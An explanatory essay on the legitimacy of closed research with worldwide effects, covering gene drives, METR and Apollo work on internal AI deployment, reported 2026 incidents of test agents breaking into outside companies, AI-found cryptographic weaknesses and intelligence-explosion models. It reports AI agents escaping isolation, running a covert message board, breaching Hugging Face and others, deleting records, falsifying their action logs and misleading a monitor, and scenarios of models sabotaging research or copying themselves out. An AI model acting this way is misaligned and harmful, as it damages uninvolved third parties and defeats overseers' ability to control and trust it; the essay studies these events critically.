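# Who bears the consequences of privately conducted research on technologies with world-wide effects

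## Why is private research not always a private matter?

Private research is research that an organisation, such as a company or university laboratory, plans and carries out on its own authority. Most of it matters little to anyone else. A firm can develop a new battery in secret for years, and people who dislike the battery can choose not to buy it. But some research done by a few people could change the circumstances of people all over the world, including those who never buy or use anything it produces. Researchers have said this about organisms engineered to spread through the wild and, more recently, about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about whether outsiders have any claim on such work while it is still going on, or only once there is a product to regulate.

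A *closed research programme* is one whose plans, methods and results are known only to the organisation doing the work and the people it chooses to tell. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that produced it; factory smoke is the usual example. *Legitimacy* is the right, not just the power, to make a decision that binds or endangers others. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. A company can be accountable without having legitimacy, as when a court punishes it for taking a risk it had no right to take. In AI, a *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. *Internal deployment* is a company's own use of an AI model it built, whether or not the public ever gets access to it.

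### The argument in premises

1. A few people decide which research to do and how to do it.
2. The effects, good or bad, reach people outside the laboratory.
3. Those people cannot opt out of the effects.
4. Choices made early in the research settle much of what the effects will be.
5. So people who have no part in the research have no part in the decision.
6. People ought to have a say in a decision that will affect them and that they cannot escape.
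7. So a closed research programme of this kind denies people a say that they ought to have.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual and can be true of one technology and false of another. Step 5 follows from them and is also descriptive. Premise 6 is the moral premise, and without it step 5 gives nobody grounds for complaint.

A defender of private research can object to this argument at several points. Premise 3 is false of most inventions, because customers can refuse them. Premise 4 is false of others, because a legislature can still tax, restrict or ban the finished product. Hardly anyone accepts premise 6 without limits, since a new bakery unavoidably affects the bakery across the road but needs nobody's permission to open. "A say" is also vague, because it might mean a hearing, a vote or a veto, which are very different demands. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to show that all four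 factual premises hold for the technology in question, and then explain how much of a say outsiders should get.

### A drug and a gene drive

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, has made this argument for more than a decade about gene drives, a technology he helped invent. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to offspring more often than chance would predict. Normally, an animal carries two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each of its offspring. If a scientist releases an edited mosquito, about half its offspring inherit the edit, and natural selection tends to remove it because it serves human purposes and not the mosquito's.

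In 2013 Esvelt saw a way round this with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. Researchers insert the genes for the tool next to the edit. In each offspring, the tool cuts the unedited copy inherited from the wild parent, and the cell repairs the break by copying the edited version. The animal then has two edited copies and passes the edit to nearly all its young, in which the process repeats. In early laboratory work on flies and mosquitoes, the change appeared in 99 percent of offspring, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology That Messes with Evolution* (2016). Later modelling in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* indicated that even a very small release could spread far, and perhaps worldwide if the species lives worldwide.

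According to VICE's *This Gene Technology Could Change the World* (2019), Esvelt's delight lasted about a day before he realized that a single researcher could do this alone. He and three colleagues published the idea in 2014, before they had built a drive. Their paper, *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, said that technologies with this much influence on the public "demand societal review and consent".

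Esvelt (2018) explains the reason most plainly in *How transparent should gene drive research be?*, by comparing gene drives with medicine. A company that develops a drug in secret doesn't limit patients' freedom, he writes, because they can refuse the drug, and nobody will withhold a life-saving drug for that secrecy alone. But a gene drive alters a whole wild population and the ecosystem around it, so nobody who lives in the area can refuse it. And because a release depends on public acceptance, early secrecy may deprive people of a remedy they would have wanted. The comparison slightly overstates patients' freedom, since they can refuse only drugs that exist, and companies choose in private which diseases to work on. Premise 4 is therefore true of drugs as well, and only premise 3 separates the two cases.

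A project on Nantucket, a Massachusetts island where about 40 percent of residents have had Lyme disease, shows how much early choices matter. Ticks pick up the infection from mice. In 2016, before building anything, Esvelt's group went to the local health board to propose altering the mice, possibly with a gene drive. The islanders preferred to do without a drive and asked the scientists to keep things as natural as possible. The group switched to mice that make antibodies against Lyme disease and pass that ability on by ordinary inheritance. Sam Telford, an epidemiologist who supports the project, admitted to VICE that a drive would probably have been easier. If the scientists had arrived with finished gene-drive mice, the residents could only have accepted or rejected them. Esvelt told MIT Technology Review that it is "meaningless" to talk of engaging the public if scientists develop the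 product first and then ask what people think of it.

Esvelt's own record also counts against leaving such plans to specialists, because he knew most about gene drives and still missed at first how they could spread beyond their target. The 2014 paper had listed conservation among their uses. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, called that a mistake. New Zealand hoped to rid itself of rats, and a drive that spreads infertility might do it. But rats carrying the drive would live on the islands for several years, and a handful could take it to another continent as stowaways. People might also move them on purpose, since rats cost the United States alone an estimated $19 billion a year. Somebody had already smuggled a rabbit-killing virus into New Zealand to protect farm incomes.

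### Publishing the plans first

Esvelt proposes that scientists publish their plans before experiments begin, so that anybody can look for flaws. He told the radio programme On the Media in 2016 that he wanted people who object to any alteration of nature to examine his group's proposals, and that a project must stop if they find a danger the scientists cannot design away. He said funders could achieve most of this by making grant proposals public. The closest existing practice is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record a study's design before they start. It is routine for clinical trials in the United States. Esvelt reported in the lecture *Editing Genomes Wisely* that his group had adopted it for all its gene drive experiments.

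Esvelt has also estimated the harm that secrecy could do. If a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria, which kills roughly half a million people a year, a ten-year delay would result in about 2.5 million deaths. If closed research carries even a 1 percent chance of causing that delay, through an accident or a public backlash, he calculated that the expected toll is 25,000 deaths and 10 million cases of illness. The 1 percent is an assumption, and the same calculation applies to public consultation. If consultation carries a 1 percent chance of delaying the drive by ten years, its expected toll is also 25,000 deaths.

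Scientists have a more immediate worry that a rival will read the plan and finish the experiment first. Esvelt told On the Media that press coverage of the Nantucket project protected him, because anybody who copied it would look bad, but he conceded that the next scientist to be open would lack that protection. The fear may fade with experience. In *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*, stolen ideas and lost intellectual property were the most frequent worry of this sort among researchers who had never preregistered a study, while those familiar with the practice took the opposite view. This may also be because people who never feared theft are the ones who try preregistration. Esvelt proposes changing the incentives for everybody at once, through journals, funders, universities and patent holders, so that no one is disadvantaged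 by going first.

Openness also informs people who might misuse the work. Esvelt's answer to this relies on particular features of gene drives. They spread slowly, taking at least 15 generations to increase a thousandfold. Anyone who sequences the DNA can spot them, and a second drive can overwrite the first, although the ecological changes may be permanent. This answer is decent for gene drives but doesn't apply to a technology that acts fast, or that nobody can detect or reverse. The title of a talk Esvelt gave with the geneticist George Church and Nathan Labenz, *Open until dangerous*, suggests that he accepts a limit to openness. In 2013 he himself told nobody at first, for a couple of weeks according to VICE, or for a month according to the essay *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*. The essay adds that a San Diego group working on its own drive considered not publishing.

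The objection from delay has grown stronger. By late 2025, no gene drive had yet been tested in a field trial. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), who belong to a group developing drives against malaria mosquitoes, blamed long-running discussions of risk and global regulation. They thought the participants confused a small trial with a full release, and they wanted confined trials soon, under the host country's authority. In *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, Esvelt (2025) thought their plan to rely on geographic barriers was reckless. But he shared their frustration, called one day of unnecessary delay "a moral catastrophe", and granted that consulting millions of people across sub-Saharan Africa is not feasible.

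His solution is to reduce the number of people affected. In a "daisy drive", the genetic parts form a chain in which each part drives the next. Nothing drives the part at the end, so ordinary inheritance dilutes it over the generations until it disappears. The next part is then lost in the same way, and so on until the whole drive stops. The effects stay near the release site, so scientists need to ask only the people who live nearby. For drives that spread without limit, Esvelt and Gemmell had earlier looked to agreement among all the affected nations, which would give people a say through their governments. Both answers are consistent with premise 6, but they show that it is harder to satisfy when the effects reach further, because more people have a claim to a say.

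None of this has led to a rule requiring scientists to publish their plans in advance. Roberts, Hackett and colleagues reported in *Taking stock* (2024) that a public registry of gene drive projects had been discussed for years, and that the need for extra transparency standards was still under discussion. At one workshop, 70 people from 14 nations considered how a registry might help or hinder fair development (UC San Diego, *Experts from 14 Nations Discuss Global Gene Drive Project Registry*, 2022). Roberts and colleagues nonetheless commended the field's openness and pointed to its many published risk assessments. They were partly assessing themselves, since their affiliations include the body that hosts the field's annual forum.

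### AI models before release

In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* applied the argument to AI. It was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it criticised developers' safety policies for commonly concentrating on testing models before public release. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but METR argued that a powerful AI model can be dangerous earlier. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it themselves. Employees may misuse it. The model may also be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. If staff have been using the model for months, a test just before release comes too late to guard against any of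 these dangers.

METR added a point about reversibility that applies premise 4 to AI. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from the public or stopping its staff from using it internally. Training is harder to reverse, because once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if the company never trains or runs the model again. Developers make the decision that creates this risk long before any launch, and METR writes that those who work in secret make it "without the public's knowledge or consent".

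METR's demands are much more limited than Esvelt's. METR asked for earlier tests, stronger security, monitoring of internal use, published policies on how a company decides to build larger models, scrutiny by independent experts and protection for whistleblowers. It did not ask companies to publish everything, because secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft. It compared this to software flaws, which a responsible finder does not announce immediately. The AI proposal therefore already accounts for the objection that openness enables misuse, which Esvelt could largely dismiss for gene drives. METR also considered testing before release necessary but insufficient.

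Three months later, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a much longer treatment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which examined why a company might keep its best models to itself. One reason is that a model able to do AI research replaces the company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Another is that selling access to the model helps competitors catch up. Stix and colleagues found only limited evidence of companies holding models back. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release and held back Voice Engine, a speech model, for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders know little about internal use. They thought it plausible that internal models run with weaker safeguards, and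 gave the example of "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

They described two routes to harm, the first of which is loss of control. If a company sets a misaligned system to work on building its successors, and the system hides its aims, it could alter the training process, weaken the software that monitors it and copy itself across the company's machines, while producing good research that earns it more freedom. By the time anybody noticed, the developers might be unable to take back control.

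The second route is possible even if AI systems behave as intended. If they speed up AI research enough to set off an *intelligence explosion*, a period of sharply accelerating progress, most of the gains might come from better software, without new data centres that outsiders could notice. A small group could then have abilities in persuasion, intelligence analysis and cyberattack that only states have had, and would need few human accomplices to use them against an elected government. Stix and colleagues treated this as a question of legitimacy as well as safety, because the group's power would have no basis in an election or constitution.

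Both routes are scenarios and are presented as such. They give reasons to think premise 2 could be true of frontier AI, but they do not show that it is. Premise 1 is easy to grant. Premise 3 holds if the scenarios do, because people who have never used a chatbot would be as exposed as paying subscribers. Premise 4 is more doubtful, because developers can change a model after release, and much of AI's effect on a society depends on the employers, schools and governments that adopt it. But early choices do determine whether there is a model to steal, and they may determine which flaws AI systems pass on to the successors they build.

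### How effects get out

Private research can affect people outside the laboratory through accidents, through deliberate use of the research, or through broader changes that it sets off. A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others.

Research can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. In 2015, researchers in San Diego made fruit flies with a self-spreading gene for yellow colouring. VICE recounted that they took precautions, but one escaped fly could have turned much of the local population yellow. The AI equivalent would be a misaligned or badly confined model that acts beyond the company's systems. Better containment is the natural remedy for such accidents.

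Containment does little to prevent deliberate use by someone who already has access to the technology. Examples include a landowner who smuggles in a gene-drive rat and, in the AI scenarios, the thief, the rogue employee and the executive. Rules about who may use a model, and people with the authority to enforce those rules against the company's own leaders, address this danger more directly than stronger containment does.

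The remaining effects can occur even if nothing escapes and everyone obeys the law. A company believed to be ahead in AI may push its rivals to hurry. Stix and colleagues argue that a company run mostly on AI labour could outcompete firms that employ people in almost any sector. The people who lost their jobs would have had no more part in the research than anyone else. Defenders of private development have their strongest argument here, because markets produce such losses all the time, and societies deal with them through taxes, welfare and competition law without giving the people who lose out a say in the research. Stix and colleagues answer that regulators and unions might be unable to keep pace with a company whose AI workforce decides and acts at machine speed. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how quickly research inside one company could advance.

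## Has research on unreleased AI already affected people outside the companies?

METR's warning that an AI model can do harm before its release came true on a small scale in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers while the companies, or firms working for them, were testing how well the models could hack. Outsiders lost some data in these accidents and had to do a good deal of repair work. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. These tests involved no break-ins, but they left people everywhere with a risk they could not measure.

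### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, by the programmer Willison (2026), summarises the test as 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular programs. In each task, a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models as *agents*, which carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. It switched off the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with its models, because they would have hidden the models' full ability, and relied on isolated computers to contain the agents.

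In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of what followed to an "internal-only research model" that a small number of its staff used. The company had trained this model to persist at hard tasks and collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other model involved was a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted responsibility on 21 July, it called the unnamed research model "pre-release", but it corrected this a week later. The correction matters because a rule covering only models intended for release would never have applied to this one.

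The first signs appeared outside hacking tests, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in training could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to break into an internal OpenAI service to reach the internet, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking whether any other agent had a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden access around then.

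OpenAI had two more chances to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed some of the holes, wiped the message board in the process and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Outsiders could not have made up for this lapse because they did not know about any of these events.

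Within about a day, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet. The best account of what they did there is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

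Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, though OpenAI had at first supposed that they went to steal the answers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and reasoned that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

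Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data to publicly visible places. They also altered a private repository, but the change did not reach any Hugging Face product. The agents also used four accounts belonging to others on four other online services, and downloaded a large private file from one user's account.

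Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, called in outside specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let their software log in, so OpenAI's test created work for people who had no connection with it.

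When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such safeguards. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried that the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm about activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face again, and learned that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day. Hugging Face had therefore known about the attack for several days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach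 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent". The article also predicted questions about liability and disclosure.

Hugging Face's own findings support the part of this account about the damage, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues had limits. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their text. Their remit excluded the events of May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

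A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. The complaint is fair when applied to the missed warnings, because OpenAI is the only source for them. But a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own negligence, so OpenAI's account of the warnings is probably true, though perhaps incomplete.

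### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, a model was looking for a hidden flag in a fictional company's network. Irregular, an outside firm, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

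The consequences differed a good deal:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.
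- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of a competitor's disclosure, notified the companies on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two companies it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Unlike Hugging Face, they might never have learned of the break-ins without Anthropic's search.

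In August Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September and withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, reasoning that the models took the real internet for part of a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, varying the evidence that the targets were real. Clearer hints made little difference to the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless and misaligned. Anyone who read only the July report would have had too mild a view of the incidents, although Anthropic deserves credit for correcting it in public.

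Meta had confirmed a similar accident on 5 August. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting Meta's Muse Spark model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's systems. The OECD's automatically written summary, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), adds that the model changed those systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) responded with a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose such incidents.

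Google's case was the last to come out. Its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. The public learned of it in September from The Wall Street Journal, and Google then confirmed it. TechSpot covered the story under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

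In July, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, also had an accident. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | How the public learned |
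|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (the cause) | Hugging Face's disclosure, then OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic's report on a search of its records |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic's second report |
| Meta | Before 5 August 2026 | 5 August | Meta's statement to the press |
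| Google | May 2026 | September | A newspaper report that Google confirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 August | The institute's own report |

The delays run from a few days, in a case where the victim had already gone public, to about eight months, in a case the developer had overlooked.

Only some of these cases involved unreleased AI. OpenAI's unnamed model, Anthropic's internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 certainly count. Anthropic has released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, although it regularly runs this kind of test before a release. It is unclear whether the versions of Muse Spark and Gemini that Irregular tested were already public. In the British case, a government tested a company's product, so the case is little evidence about private research, though it shows that public bodies can also lose control of an AI model.

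### A discovery that affects everyone

Cryptography keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, would take impossibly long to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

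The companies told the US government first, reporting their findings "promptly" and consulting it closely about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies told the public that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, the companies confirmed in their statement that these discoveries were theirs. People in other countries rely on the same mathematics, but they were not consulted and learned of the discoveries from a press release.

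The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) lists what the two companies withheld: the names of the affected algorithms, the methods, and the exact dates of discovery. The companies have also restricted access to the findings.

There is a good case for this silence, because an attacker who knew which algorithm was weak would know where to look, and might repeat the discovery with a capable AI model. A company can repair a flaw in its own program before the details are published, but no single company can repair a weakness in mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected algorithm has to replace it, which can take years, and publishing the method early would leave them exposed until they did. The warning is useful even without the details, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is at fault.

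Anthropic publishes some of this work. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to decide whether to publish based on whether publication would endanger anyone. That is a sensible criterion, but the company is making the decision on everyone else's behalf.

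People who run computer systems could act on the December warning by moving to the new standards sooner, but they could not tell which of their systems were most at risk and should be changed first. Anthropic and OpenAI could tell, and they brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. People who use a bank or a messaging service could do little except wait for it to change. If the weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, switching later will not protect messages that a spy has already copied.

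Outsiders also could not judge how worried to be. The three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice on the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both assessments may be right, since a weakness can be serious without being immediately usable, but the public could not check. Bitcoin owners were left particularly uncertain, because Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, a type of mathematics that the companies neither named as affected nor cleared. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement and fell back the same afternoon, as traders guessed whether the currency was affected.

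The discovery was alarming, but that alone does not make it a harm. The weaknesses would exist even if the companies had never looked, and a hostile government or a criminal might have found them first. The companies argue that early discovery gives defenders time, and judging by the little that is public, they are probably right. But the research also changed the risk that billions of people face, and those people had no say in when the companies should issue a warning or how much it should contain.

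### What the accidents do and do not establish

The argument against closed research claims that its effects reach outsiders (premise 2) and that outsiders cannot opt out (premise 3). Both premises are true of at least some AI research. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no chance to refuse. There is also some support for premise 4, on the importance of early choices, because OpenAI had decided during training to make its research model persistent and collaborative, and both traits contributed to the attack.

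Whether the agents went "rogue" is disputed. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who rejects the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepts it for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model developed malicious aims of its own. Neither thinks the agents acted out of malice towards Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its servers regardless of whether the word applies.

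Woodward's point is somewhat reassuring. The companies had told their models to hack and had removed the safeguards, so the accidents may be a poor guide to how AI behaves in other work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the spreadsheet agent of 8 May had no instructions to attack anything, and when it could not open some files, it tried to break into an OpenAI service and failed. One such episode is thin evidence, though it does show that the behaviour is not confined to hacking tests.

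The accidents also appear to be rare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is evidence against a large hidden total at Anthropic, but it is weakened by the search's partial reliance on AI models. When Anthropic tested one type of automated monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into classifying the targets as simulated. The incidents are also not fully independent. Irregular supplied the test environment for all the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so its working practices may explain what might otherwise look like an industry-wide trend.

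The victims of these incidents lost data and working time. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, and OpenAI was able to shut down its research model. A catastrophe would require agents that did far more damage or that people could not stop. No incident so far has involved either, so these incidents do not prove that AI research could cause a catastrophe.

Some observers worry that similar incidents will do more harm as models become more capable. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work on AI at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had now become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. Willison quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer, who pointed out that if the agents' message board were email or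 a chat service, and the agents were people's personal assistants, the result would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, suggests that it might be the last warning anyone gets. Anthropic cites its own incidents as a reason for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development. These are forecasts about more capable models, and the events of one summer are not enough to estimate how likely they are to come true.

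Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, the agents had succeeded in places, always on a small scale. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model, from the same family as the company's next product, came across material that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's network and used it to regain administrator access. This was a day before OpenAI connected the first model to Hugging Face.

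## How could research inside one company come to affect everyone?

The accidents of 2026 harmed a few organisations. Private AI research could affect far more people if AI systems took over the research. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. This loop could set off an intelligence explosion. People disagree about whether the loop would speed up or slow down, and about whether only one company would have such a loop.

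### Good's argument and its gap

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

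Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply that the machine could design a better successor but not how much better. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next is 5 percent better than that, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast, and Good's argument doesn't guarantee that.

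In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He looked for answers in chess programs, economic growth and the evolution of the human brain. According to Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen and would last "months or years, or days or seconds". A range that wide suggests that his evidence gave little indication of speed.

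In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed at which an AI system improves as *optimisation power*, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, its resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power rises with its ability, so improvement speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Bostrom was uncertain, but he thought the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might plausibly take only days or weeks.

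Neither term in Bostrom's ratio had a number. In 2025, two papers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to supply some. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether progress would accelerate once AI could do all AI research, and Davidson and Houlden asked how far and how fast it would go. Both papers hold the supply of computer chips fixed and consider only software, meaning everything else that makes AI better, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. If software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, as Stix and colleagues thought possible, a company could have one in the data centres it already owns.

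### The growth model

Call the level of software S. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work, for instance by running twice as many AI researchers. Call research effort R. Economists who study innovation commonly use a model in which software grows at the rate

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as software improves. The equation has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, with R^λ as optimisation power and S^β as recalcitrance.

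While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S, because better software means more AI researchers. Replacing R with S makes g proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio λ/β, known as the *returns to research* or r, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Because r is also roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, researchers can estimate it from the history of human research, before AI can do all the research itself.

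In this model, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | Accelerating case | Slowing case |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| r | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
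| Time to a thousandfold improvement | About 40 months | About 75 years |

After a year, the level of software has doubled in both cases, so measuring that level alone would not distinguish them. In the accelerating case, though, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 months, or 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707). The first thousandfold improvement takes 40 months, and the second takes a little over five weeks.

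Software cannot become infinitely good in month 41. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of those must be the best. Ord adds that each cycle of improvement takes time, because someone or something must design, train and test the new system. He calls this the *generation time*. If it never falls below, say, a week, only finitely many improvements fit into 41 months, and each is finite. He thinks progress would more plausibly speed up as AI replaces slow human work, settle into steady exponential growth at a machine's pace, and finally level off. The acceleration must therefore end, but software may improve a thousandfold first.

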